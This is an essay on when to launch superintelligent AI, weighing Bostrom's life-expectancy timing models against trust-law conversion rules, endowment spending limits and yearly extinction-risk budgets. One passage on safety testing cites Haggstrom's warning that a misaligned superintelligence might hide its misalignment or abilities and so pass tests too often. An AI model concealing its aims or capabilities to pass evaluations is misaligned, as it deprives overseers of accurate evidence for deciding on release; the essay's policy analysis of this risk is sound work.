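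The best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Near-superintelligent AI might spread biological weapons or provoke a war. If such dangers doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20 per cent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. A cure for ageing that did not need superintelligence would lengthen the best pause. If it lowered the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 50 per cent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

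The case for speed is therefore strongest if only superintelligence can greatly extend lives. Bostrom treats other routes to longer lives as variations on his model and does not estimate how likely they are. He doubts that near-superintelligent AI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. But a superintelligence's treatments would also need testing and distribution. It might do both faster, but his models leave no time for either, because the longer lives start on the day of the launch.

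A steward would not know the true risk either, so another version of the model adds safety tests. The risk when the system first exists has seven possible values, from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails with probability r. After each result, the steward updates the odds of each value and decides whether to launch. A system with an 80 per cent risk passes only one test in five, but a fairly dangerous system with a 20 per cent risk passes four in five, so the steward cannot distinguish it from a safe one after a few passes.

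Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because the steward can launch early when results are good. The model assumes that a dangerous system fails tests as often as it should. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with human interests, might hide its misalignment or abilities. A system that did this would pass too often, and the steward would launch too early.

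### Why the old and the young would choose different dates

Few people have a life expectancy close to the average of 40 more years. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, as before. Someone who can expect five more years has a yearly death rate of 1/5, so under the formula she should accept any risk below 65 per cent and launch immediately. Someone who can expect 60 more years should wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13 per cent. If society waited that long, about 92 per cent of people with a life expectancy of five years would die before the launch.

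Present hardship matters as well as age. Bostrom argues that people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, so a prioritarian steward would launch sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, which might favour delay. He finds that this narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but doesn't close it.

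Such a steward has to decide what counts as being badly off, like a trustee who favours a needy income beneficiary in the way Lord Justice Staughton suggested in *Nestle*. An 80-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life. A child may have many years ahead, but she will have had only a short life if a failed launch kills her at ten.

Bostrom considers several ways to give more weight to people who are worse off. If people are worse off when they have fewer years left, the old get more weight and the launch should come sooner. If they are worse off when they have lived fewer years, the young get more weight. Bostrom rejects this second measure by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old's claim to it does not seem stronger. He thinks total lifespan is a more plausible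 measure. In rich countries it would also favour an earlier launch, because people around 80 have the shortest total life expectancy.

The main alternative is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On this view, the best wait would be significantly longer, since the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose a normal lifespan. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

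He thinks the effects of affection within families roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their parents and grandparents. That may be right for people alive now, but it leaves out what grandparents want for grandchildren who have not been born.

### Longer lives or higher incomes

The acceptable risk is much lower if AI makes people richer without extending their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and the acceptable total risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality.

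A simplified example shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year while it runs, that each year of running it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people now value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Consumption stays constant once the AI stops, and the planner cares only about reaching that final level alive. The planner should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because from then on a 1 per cent risk of extinction outweighs 10 per cent growth.

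With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If welfare is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's level, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that welfare is 7 − 1/c, the planner should stop after four and a half years. Consumption would rise by 57 per cent, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

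In the second case, welfare starts at 6 and can never rise above 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify more than a 14 per cent risk of death. Extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, since each one brings a full year's welfare. Doubling a person's remaining years doubles her total welfare and could justify a 50 per cent risk, even if she never became richer. Predictions that AI will bring rapid growth are therefore weak support for taking large risks, which would be worth taking only if AI saved or extended lives.

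### How a pause could backfire

In the timing models, a steward can simply choose the launch date. Bostrom accepts that nobody has that much control, and he lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects if the rules exempted national security. Parties to an international agreement might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.

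A long pause could also create risks. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers held back, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended, leaving society little time to adapt. Enforcing the pause might require powerful surveillance and control. A temporary ban might also become permanent, so that the benefits never came. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone intending it, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait.

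The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban might avoid some military exemptions, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which American and Chinese projects suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

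All of these problems are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, so we can't conclude from the list that a pause would do more harm than good. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign could still bring more funding for safety work. Most of the problems are reasons to design and time a pause carefully. They are much weaker reasons to hurry, since a race can also shift development to careless groups or military projects.

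### What the calculation leaves out

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as with a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Both slightly exceed the 40 years expected without a launch, so the simple model favours both, although almost everyone would regard the first as an atrocity. The second is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants.

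The problem also arises at less extreme figures. In the basic timing model, the launch in the main example, which carries a 19 per cent risk, has the same value as one that would certainly kill 19 per cent of those still alive.

Bostrom replied to this objection in an online discussion, saying that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. There may also be reasons to treat deliberately killing some people differently from allowing a technology to develop, and a lottery that gives everyone the same chance still produces very unequal results. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but the formula includes none of them, so anyone who relies on them has accepted that life expectancy alone cannot settle when to launch.

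Haggstrom, who wrote a 2016 book on the dangers of new technology, objects that the paper mostly replaces what people want with an estimate of what would be good for them. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and few would accept even 1 per cent. An advocate of the calculation could reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom considers that unacceptable paternalism when everyone's life is at stake. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that the paper never mentions consent.

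The comparison with surgery makes his objection stronger. A patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon says it would increase her life expectancy, perhaps because she wants to see her daughter's wedding next month. Replying to a similar criticism beneath the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that an analysis could help her make it. He added that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the patient risks only her own life, while a steward would risk everyone's, including the lives of those who had refused.

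Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom ignores later generations in the paper and protects himself by saying that he is only exploring one point of view. Bostrom does say in the paper that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy. In the online discussion he went further, saying he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct or that he would endorse it after considering everything. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, which made its implications worth studying. He also conceded that people might quote the paper as a general argument for speed.

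The paper's presentation makes readers more likely to miss its limits. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on a widely read economics blog, introduced the paper by quoting its abstract, which states the person-affecting view but not the disclaimer about policy. The paper's conclusion also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if later people do not count, since a patient who dies in surgery usually leaves other people behind.

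## Must a steward give up something that pays well now but may destroy the capital?

From 1802 until 2013, English law often required trustees who held an asset that paid well but might lose its capital to sell it and buy something safer, even though the income beneficiary would then receive less. A steward with a powerful but poorly understood AI system seems to hold a similar asset, but this rule, known as conversion, works only because a trustee can sell the asset at a fair price, and a steward cannot sell the risk of a catastrophe.

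### The rule in Howe v Earl of Dartmouth

In *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, considered a will that left property to one person for life (the life tenant) and then to others. The estate included annuities, which would keep paying the life tenant while leaving less and less for the others. Eldon held that trustees should sell such property and buy 3 per cent government stock, and that the life tenant could have only the income from the stock. *Commentary on the Rules of Conversion of Trust Funds*, an article in a Canadian law school journal, traces the whole doctrine to his brief remark that "the advantage, if any, ought not to accrue to the tenant for life".

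Later judges applied the rule to the residue of an estate, which is what remains after debts and specific gifts, but not to land. If the residue included a wasting or hazardous investment that neither the will nor the general law allowed trustees to buy, they had to sell it. A copyright is a wasting asset because it expires, and a share in a speculative mine is hazardous because the mine may fail. In *Healey v. Toppan* (1864), a New Hampshire court described the English rule as well established and applied the same reasoning to corn, wine and livestock, which a life tenant could use up.

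The rule also protected the income beneficiary. Some property, such as a life insurance policy or a right to inherit when somebody else dies, pays nothing for years. A widow with a life interest might die before it paid anything, so trustees had to sell this property too and buy something that gave her an income.

A Canadian case from 1971, *Re Smith*, extended the same idea. According to the Law Commission's 2004 consultation paper, a man had put oil company shares in trust for his mother for life, and he would get them back if he outlived her. The shares rose in value but paid her little. He asked the trustees not to sell, and they agreed. The Ontario courts held that the trustees had breached their duty to keep an even hand, although the trust gave them absolute discretion to keep the shares. The Commission thought the decision was right in principle but could not reconcile it with earlier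 cases.

Judges based the 1802 rule on a presumption that the testator, the person who made the will, wanted the widow and the grandchildren to enjoy the same property in turn. A testator who wanted something else could say so. A steward has no testator whose wishes it could presume, so a duty to convert would have to rest on the more general duty of impartiality.

### Sharing the money until the sale

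Trustees could not always sell at once, so a second part of the rule limited what the income beneficiary received in the meantime. She got a fixed return, 4 per cent in every reported case after 1920, on the asset's estimated value. Anything above that went into capital, and she also received the income from this added capital. If the asset paid less than 4 per cent, the trustees could not make up the difference from capital, so she had to wait for a later surplus or the sale.

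Suppose an estate includes a copyright worth £10,000, which will pay about £1,230 a year for ten years and then expire. If the widow took all of it, she would receive £12,300 and the grandchildren would get nothing. If the trustees sold it immediately and invested the money at 4 per cent, she would receive £400 a year for life and the grandchildren would eventually get £10,000. If the trustees failed to sell but applied the sharing rule, £830 a year would go into capital, adding up to £8,300 by the time the copyright expired. The grandchildren would get less than from an immediate sale because the widow's 4 per cent is calculated on the copyright's original value even as that value falls.

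For property that paid nothing yet, waiting was usually better than selling, since few buyers pay well for money they will receive at some unknown date. An 1883 case, *Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts*, allowed for this by treating part of the eventual payment as overdue income. If the trustees receive a sum S after n years and the interest rate is r, the share that belongs to capital is

C = S/(1 + r)^n

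The income beneficiary receives the rest. For example, if £10,000 arrives five years after the death, the rate is 4 per cent and there is no tax, then £10,000/1.04^5, or about £8,219, goes to capital and about £1,781 goes to the income beneficiary. This is because £8,219 invested at the date of death would have grown to £10,000, so the other £1,781 is interest she should have received. If the money took 20 years to arrive, her share would be about £5,436.

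### The Providence buildings

American courts have cited impartiality itself in requiring trustees to convert assets. In *Dennis v. Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank* (1984), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit considered a trust that began in 1920 under Alice Sullivan's will. Her living descendants received the income, and those still alive in 1991 would receive the capital. The trust's most important assets were part-shares in three commercial buildings in central Providence, Rhode Island, all built before 1900.

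The trust paid out more than $34,000 a year on average. Its shares in the buildings were worth more than $300,000 in 1920. The trustee, a bank, sold them in 1945, 1970 and 1979 for a total of $185,000, each time at or near their lowest value. Two of Mrs Sullivan's great-grandchildren sued.

The bank had some excuses. In the 1920s, with a court's approval, it had let two of the buildings on very long leases that required the tenants to do repairs. The depression of the 1930s made good tenants hard to find, and in the 1950s people and businesses left for the suburbs. But the bank did not value the buildings regularly or keep proper records, and it produced no accounts for 55 years. There was no evidence that its officers had consulted property experts about the decline or tried to renovate, and there was evidence that they had done little more than agree when the income beneficiaries asked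 for the largest possible income. Judge Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote that "in a sense, the payments ate away the trust's capital".

The trial court held that the bank should have sold by 1950. The bank objected that this judgment relied on hindsight. Breyer accepted that the objection might have been a good answer to a charge of imprudence, since every sale in 1950 had a pessimistic seller and an optimistic buyer, and no trustee could know which was right. But the bank was accused of unfairness, and Breyer compared it to a trustee who overplants a farm, which raises income for a few years and ruins the soil. That trustee knows, or plainly ought to know, that the extra crops will harm the people who inherit the farm.

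This distinction is sound because selling did not require the bank to predict prices better than anyone else. A buyer in 1950 would have paid for the high future rents, and that money would have gone into capital instead of to the income beneficiaries. The court still had to expect some foresight from the bank when it set the date. It chose 1950 as the latest time the bank could claim not to know about the problem, and an expert's evidence suggested that the causes of the move to the suburbs were visible by then.

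The bank also relied on a 1953 ruling that had let the trust buy a further 1/32 share of one of the buildings. A guardian had represented the great-grandchildren, then minors, at that hearing. The First Circuit replied that the earlier court had considered only whether the purchase was prudent, and that nobody had asked it whether keeping the buildings was fair to both sides.

The trial court calculated the bank's debt by subtracting the $130,000 that the trust eventually got for the two remaining shares from their 1950 value of about $290,000. For each of 32 years, it added 4 per cent of the $160,000 loss, made up of 3.6 per cent for inflation and 0.4 per cent for real growth, and ordered the bank to pay about $365,000. The appeal court removed the 0.4 per cent for lack of evidence, which left $345,246.56. Breyer noticed other problems with the arithmetic, such as the failure to adjust the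 later sale prices for inflation, but nobody had appealed on those points. Leaving out that adjustment favoured the bank, and so did adding inflation as simple interest, since compounding the 3.6 per cent would have produced about $496,000.

The court presumed that money reinvested in 1950 would have kept pace with inflation, so the great-grandchildren did not face the problem of proof that had defeated Miss Nestle. It also upheld the bank's removal as trustee because the lawsuit had caused so much ill feeling. The trial judge had found no malice or bad faith, and the trustee, as in *Re Smith*, had simply done what one side asked.

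### Why England abolished the fixed rules

The 1802 rule depended on knowing which investments were dangerous, and opinion about that changed. According to *Commentary on the Rules of Conversion of Trust Funds*, lawyers in the early twentieth century treated everything except Consols, a kind of British government stock, as property that was wearing out. In 2004 the Law Commission reported that most people considered shares the best way to preserve capital over the long term, because they tended to keep up with inflation. Shares had also come to pay less income than government stock. Limiting the income beneficiary to 4 per cent therefore made little sense, because dividends were already lower than that and she was now the one more likely to need protection.

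The *Trustee Act 2000* had meanwhile allowed trustees to buy almost any investment, so very few investments were still unauthorised. The rules also required troublesome calculations, usually over small sums. In the Commission's own example of the *Chesterfield* formula, the capital figure was £30 too high. Lawyers routinely excluded the rules from the wills they drafted, and most trustees without legal advice had never heard of them.

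Trustees now had to be fair across the whole portfolio, so a single investment could favour one side if others made up for it. They would breach their duty if they systematically chose investments with high growth and low income, or the reverse. In its 2009 report, the Law Commission recommended abolishing the old rules for new trusts. Everyone who commented on the rules in the consultation agreed, some with reservations. Edward Nugee, a senior barrister who had reservations, warned that an income beneficiary could still have a fair claim to compensation when property paid out after years without income. The Commission accepted that abolition might cause some unfairness, but thought that trustees who bought such property should balance it with investments that paid an income.

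The *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* removed the rules in England and Wales for trusts created on or after 1 October 2013, though a settlor can put them back by saying so. Trustees may still sell anything the old rule would have made them sell, but they now have to use their judgement instead of following a fixed instruction. Their general duty to keep a fair balance also remains, according to the Act's explanatory notes.

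### What conversion would mean for AI

A steward who quickly releases a system it poorly understands is like a trustee who keeps a hazardous investment for its income. Converting to something safer would not require the steward to give up AI altogether. The steward could offer narrower systems, such as one that designs drugs but cannot act on its own, release a general system to a few users first, or test it for longer. OpenAI did something similar when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released a later model within weeks.

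How much people alive now lose by waiting for a safer system depends on how good the substitute is. Suppose a general system has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone if the steward releases it today and a 1 per cent chance after two more years of testing, and a narrower system with no such risk is available in the meantime. With about 8 billion people alive, the testing would prevent an expected 80 million deaths. If the general system would save a million lives a year and the narrower one 700,000, waiting would mean 600,000 fewer lives saved over the two years. Using the narrower system while testing the general one would therefore be much better for people alive now, even without counting later generations.

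The result changes if only the general system could end ageing and disease, as in Bostrom's model. At today's death rate, a two-year delay could then lead to up to 124 million deaths, more than the 80 million that testing would be expected to prevent. Conversion would harm the living on balance, and the case for it would depend on how much weight future people receive. The first question about a risky system is therefore how much of its benefit people could get more safely. The decision in *Dennis* also depended on a practical alternative, because the bank had not shown that selling the buildings and reinvesting the money would have been impractical.

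The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, which the First Circuit quoted, also lets a trustee keep an asset that is losing value if the trustee sets aside enough of the income to make up for the loss. An AI company could likewise spend part of its revenue to repair the harm its products gradually do, for instance by retraining people whose skills have declined because they rely on AI. This would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the repairs. Spending money on safety research in advance could lower the risk, but the steward should wait for the research to succeed before relying on it.

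*Dennis* applies most directly to slow and visible harm. The bank could have watched the buildings decline, whereas a dangerous AI system might work well until it failed. But the bank was also at fault for not looking. A steward who never measured the risks, or who left the decision to its customers, could not use ignorance as an excuse. The 1953 ruling also matters here, because even a sound official finding that a release is worth the risk overall would not show that the release is fair to the people who bear the risk.

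### A ban that never ends

A permanent ban on advanced AI might preserve the capital well, but it would resemble property that never pays the living anything. In *Re Smith*, the trustees were at fault for keeping oil shares that preserved the capital well but paid the mother little. A steward who always chose more safety, however small the gain and however many patients were waiting, would likewise be favouring later people.

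The *Chesterfield* rule allowed trustees to wait when waiting was better for the trust as a whole, as long as the income beneficiary eventually got her share of the proceeds. A temporary delay in releasing AI could be fair on similar terms if, for example, people who had grown old or ill during the delay were first in line for the new treatments. But the rule divides proceeds once they arrive, and a permanent ban would never produce any. Even under a temporary delay, some patients would die before a cure was available and could not be compensated, whereas a trustee can still pay a dead beneficiary's overdue income to her estate.

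A trustee could also give the widow an income at once by selling a future payment to someone willing to wait for it. A government could do part of this by borrowing against the growth it expects from AI and spending the money on today's hospitals. That might help poor people a good deal, but it would not help someone whose disease has no treatment yet.

### Risks that nobody can buy

When a trustee sells shares in a risky mine, the mine may still fail, but the buyer chose to take that risk and bears the loss. Selling a dangerous AI system to another company would leave everyone in as much danger as before, so the steward would have to withhold the system or make it safer. The steward would then have no sale proceeds to make up for the benefits that people lost. Today's patients would therefore lose more from conversion than the widow did, because she at least kept the income from the new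 investments.

The modern test, which judges an investment by its effect on the whole portfolio, is only partly useful here. A trustee with £1 million who puts £50,000 into a mine can lose no more than that £50,000, but a steward cannot limit an AI catastrophe to a twentieth of humanity's future by being careful elsewhere. Part of the test still applies, because a system that adds one danger may reduce others, such as pandemics, so the steward has to consider the total risk. But good returns from other technologies cannot compensate for a system that might kill everyone, so the older practice of examining each hazardous asset separately suits this kind of risk better.

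The history of shares is a reason to be careful about which things we label safe or hazardous. A trustee who followed the nineteenth-century list would have kept the fund in government stock, believing this was safe, while inflation reduced its value. Delaying AI could be the same kind of mistake if the world without it is more dangerous than it looks. A rule that calls a type of system hazardous should therefore state the reasons and set a date for reviewing them. Judges used the same 4 per cent rate in every reported case for four decades after 1920, and lawyers then mostly avoided the rule instead of asking a court to update it.

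But the change in opinion about shares does not show that people usually exaggerate new dangers. Investors learned about shares over generations, as many companies failed while the rest of the economy carried on. Developers can learn from small AI failures in the same way, which is a good argument for limited releases. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the evidence for removing the label from the most dangerous systems has to come from tests and smaller incidents.

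## How fast may the benefits be paid out?

A fund that pays out no more than its return after inflation can keep paying forever. Many American trustees and charities now follow this principle instead of spending only interest, dividends and rent. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a yearly limit on the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Stewards would release systems slowly enough to stay within it. Such a limit could restrain a steward, but it would not preserve humanity's future the way a spending rule preserves a fund, because later returns cannot make up for risks already taken.

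### From income to total return

Under the old practice, a trustee paid the income beneficiary the cash that the investments produced and kept any rise in their value as capital. In the earlier example of a £1,000,000 fund, bonds therefore favoured the widow and shares favoured her grandchildren, although the shares earned more in total.

The total return on those shares is 6 per cent a year, a 2 per cent dividend plus 4 per cent growth. A trustee who invests for total return chooses the best portfolio first and then decides separately how much to pay out. If the trustee bought the shares and paid the widow 4 per cent of the fund's value each year, selling a few shares to do so, she would get £40,000 in the first year and about £58,000 in the twentieth. Over the 20 years she would receive £972,000, nearly as much as the £1 million from the bonds. Her grandchildren would get a fund worth £823,000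 in today's money, instead of the £554,000 the bonds would leave.

A trustee with the power to adjust can treat some capital as income or some income as capital. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* (2018), an American model statute, allows an independent trustee to adjust without a court's approval if the trustee determines that this will help to administer the trust impartially. The 1997 version allowed it only if the trustee could not be impartial otherwise. According to the official comments, the power is for correcting the side effects of investment decisions, and a trustee may not use it to give beneficiaries more or less than the trust's terms entitle them to.

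A unitrust makes most of these adjustments unnecessary. It pays the income beneficiary a fixed percentage of the fund's total value each year, regardless of how much income the fund earned. The Uniform Law Commission suggests that the name reflects a "unity" of interest, since current and future beneficiaries both benefit when the fund grows. By the end of 2016, 36 states allowed trustees to convert an ordinary trust into a unitrust.

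The two sides still disagree about the percentage. The 2018 Act limits it to between 3 and 5 per cent only if the trust qualifies for certain tax benefits or the trustee is not independent. Other trustees may choose a different rate, or one that varies with market data. The range comes from a 2003 Treasury regulation, which accepts a rate within it as a reasonable way to divide the total return. According to the text published by the Florida Senate, Florida sets the same limits for trustees who are not independent and ties the rate within those limits to a federal interest rate.

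The trustee still has a good deal to decide within that range. At 3 per cent, the widow's fund would exactly keep pace with inflation, while at 5 per cent the grandchildren would get about £676,000 in today's money, a third less than at 3 per cent.

James Garland, who writes about investment for endowments and family trusts, thinks unitrusts are generally a poor idea. In the summaries collected in *Publications, Speeches, and Papers by James P. Garland*, he objects that many beneficiaries cannot cope when their payments fall with the market, and that trustees will try to guess the market's direction. He would base spending on what a fund's investments earn and judge fairness between generations by cash flow. He has a point, because a share's price can halve while the company earns as much as before.

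### What an endowment may spend

An endowment is a fund that, under the terms of the gift, a charity may not spend all at once. A 1972 model statute let American charities spend a prudent amount of an endowment's growth, as long as the fund stayed above the dollar value of the original gifts. After decades of inflation, that minimum protected very little. But if the market fell soon after a gift arrived, a charity that invested for growth might be unable to spend any of the gift for years.

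The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006) removed the floor. Subject to the donor's instructions, a charity may spend as much as it judges prudent for the fund's purposes and intended duration. It must consider, where relevant, preserving the fund, the charity's purposes and other resources, economic conditions, inflation or deflation, the expected total return and its own investment policy. The official comments assume that the charity will try to maintain the gifts' purchasing power.

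States can also adopt a presumption that a charity acts imprudently if it spends more than 7 per cent of an endowment's value in one year, with that value averaged over at least three years. The charity can rebut the presumption with evidence that the spending was prudent, for instance because it had spent nothing for three years while planning a new building. Utah adopted the presumption in the Utah Code's *Rebuttable presumption of imprudence*, while a drafting committee in Kansas left it out.

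Supporters of the presumption thought it would discourage charities from spending too fast. Opponents feared that charities would treat anything below 7 per cent as safe, although the drafters had seen evidence that few funds could sustain spending more than 5 per cent. Both could be right, since the 7 per cent threshold may restrain reckless charities while encouraging careful ones to spend more.

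Most universities also smooth their payments so that a bad year in the markets does not force sudden cuts. Michigan State University's *CIF Programmatic Spending Policy Calculation* for the year ending June 2026 uses this formula:

payment per unit = 4.80% × average unit value over 20 quarters = 0.048 × $9.3196 = $0.4473

A unit is a share in the university's pooled fund. In July 2024, the last quarter in the average, a unit was worth $10.96, so the payment was only about 4.1 per cent of that value. The average also lags when the unit value falls. If a steady unit value suddenly fell by 30 per cent and stayed there, the average would be only 6 per cent lower after a year.

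Of the 270 institutions in Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026), 75 per cent base spending on a percentage of an average market value, 7 per cent raise the previous year's spending by inflation or a set percentage, and 15 per cent combine the two methods. Yale combined them in the 1980s, according to Hansmann's *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990). Each year it spent 70 per cent of the previous year's spending plus 30 per cent of 4.5 per cent of the endowment's current value.

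Smoothing can hold back a great deal of money in a good year. Blonigen and Lee (2026), in *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*, report that Harvard distributed $2.6 billion from its endowment that year, roughly a sixth of what the endowment earned. Harvard also cut its workforce that year.

### Guardians of the future

The economist James Tobin described the thinking behind this restraint in 1974, in a passage that Hansmann quotes. He called endowment trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He wrote that they assume their university is immortal and want to know how much it can spend every year for ever. They have no pure time preference, and they don't count on future gifts to justify spending more now. Hansmann notes that Tobin was describing their thinking and did not clearly endorse it.

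If a fund starts at V₀, earns a real return of g a year and pays out a share p, its value after n years, in today's money, is

V = V₀ × (1 + g − p)^n

A fund that earns 5 per cent a year and pays out 4 per cent will be about 1.64 times as large after 50 years. If it pays out 5 per cent, it will stay the same size, and if it pays out 7 per cent, it will shrink to about 36 per cent of its original value over the same period. The 7 per cent payout would give beneficiaries more than the 5 per cent payout for the first 17 years and less in every year after that. Tobin's guardians are supposed to prevent early beneficiaries from gaining in this way at the expense of everyone who comes later.

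Universities have often saved more than this rule requires. In all but one year between 1920 and 1985, Yale's spending from its endowment, net of new gifts, was well below the 4.5 per cent real return it thought it could earn. On Hansmann's figures, the endowment grew twelvefold after inflation. More recently, the 657 institutions in NACUBO-Commonfund's *Summary and Key Insights from the 2025 NCSE* spent $33.4 billion from endowments of $944.3 billion, or about 3.5 per cent.

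### Saving for people who will be richer

Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, thought that fairness between generations was a very weak reason for universities to save. If the economy keeps growing, later students will be richer than today's, so a university that saves for them takes from the poorer group to help the richer one. Fairness would seem to require universities to borrow now and have later students repay the debt through higher fees. The James G. Martin Center's *The Endowment Trap* makes the same objection with cartoon characters, asking why Pebbles Flintstone should get a skimpy scholarship so that Judy Jetson can have the same benefits in the space age. Economists who give later consumption less weight because they expect later people to be richer are applying growth discounting.

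Hansmann also gives the best reply. Endowments had earned a real return of about 4 per cent a year over 60 years, while American income per person had grown by about 2 per cent a year. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. At these rates, a dollar saved for 50 years would grow to $7.11 and go to someone about 2.7 times as rich, so it would do about 2.6 times as much good as a dollar spent today.

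But Hansmann points out that this is an argument for efficiency, because the money still goes from poorer people to richer ones. It doesn't support Tobin's steady payout either, because if saving does that much good, the trustees should save more than the rule requires. Hansmann argues that a constant payout is best only in very unusual cases.

A defender of Tobin's trustees could also argue that the trustees are not responsible for evening out wealth between generations. Donors gave the money to keep a library or a professorship going, which will still cost money in 2100 however rich its users are. Economic growth might also fail, and a university would then need its reserves most. These are good reasons to keep an endowment, but not to let it grow without limit.

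Courts sometimes limit how long a charitable fund may accumulate income. *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty* (Brody, 1997) describes a Pennsylvania will that left about $50,000 for Masonic homes but ordered trustees to add much of the income to the fund for 400 years, until it reached almost $15 million. In 1964 the court made the income available straight away, because it was reluctant to let the fund grow "at the expense of immediate social needs".

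Hansmann's objection partly applies to AI, because if later people will be richer, stewards have less reason to save AI's wealth for them. But the objection does not justify exposing later people to a greater risk of extinction, because wealth does not help people killed in a catastrophe, and if their lives are better than ours, they have more to lose.

### A yearly limit on catastrophic risk

A steward who followed Tobin's trustees would ask how much risk AI could pose each year without using up humanity's future. Suppose that governments set a maximum yearly probability of existential catastrophe from all AI systems together. A steward whose new model would push the total over the limit would have to delay it, offer it to fewer people or make it safer first. If the risk is r every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is

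S = (1 − r)^n

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent leaves about a 95 per cent chance of survival over 50 years, and a risk of 1 per cent leaves about 61 per cent. The last column below assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 800,000 |
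| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 8 million |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 80 million |

Even a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction is high by the standards of other dangerous industries. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable in British nuclear power, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. The extinction risk would expose everyone on Earth to a chance of death ten times the unacceptable level.

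But a limit of 0.1 per cent could also greatly harm people alive now. In the main example from Bostrom's timing model, the best plan for the living is to launch after 9.4 years. A steward who had to wait until the risk fell to 0.1 per cent would launch after 59 years, when about 77 per cent of the people alive at the start would have died.

A yearly limit is also poorly suited to a danger that comes all at once. A launch might carry a one-time 5 per cent risk of extinction and, if it succeeds, end all further danger. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to the same danger after 51 years and keeps growing. The limit would forbid the launch but allow the constant risk, although the launch would be safer for humanity in the long run. A limit on total risk over a century would treat the two more consistently, but it would let today's stewards leave none of the allowance for their successors.

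### Published proposals for risk budgets

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 treat risk as a budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes dividing a developer's risk tolerance between different capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on a test of hacking skills needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. Linking a test result, a safeguard and a probability in this way is useful because an outsider could challenge each step.

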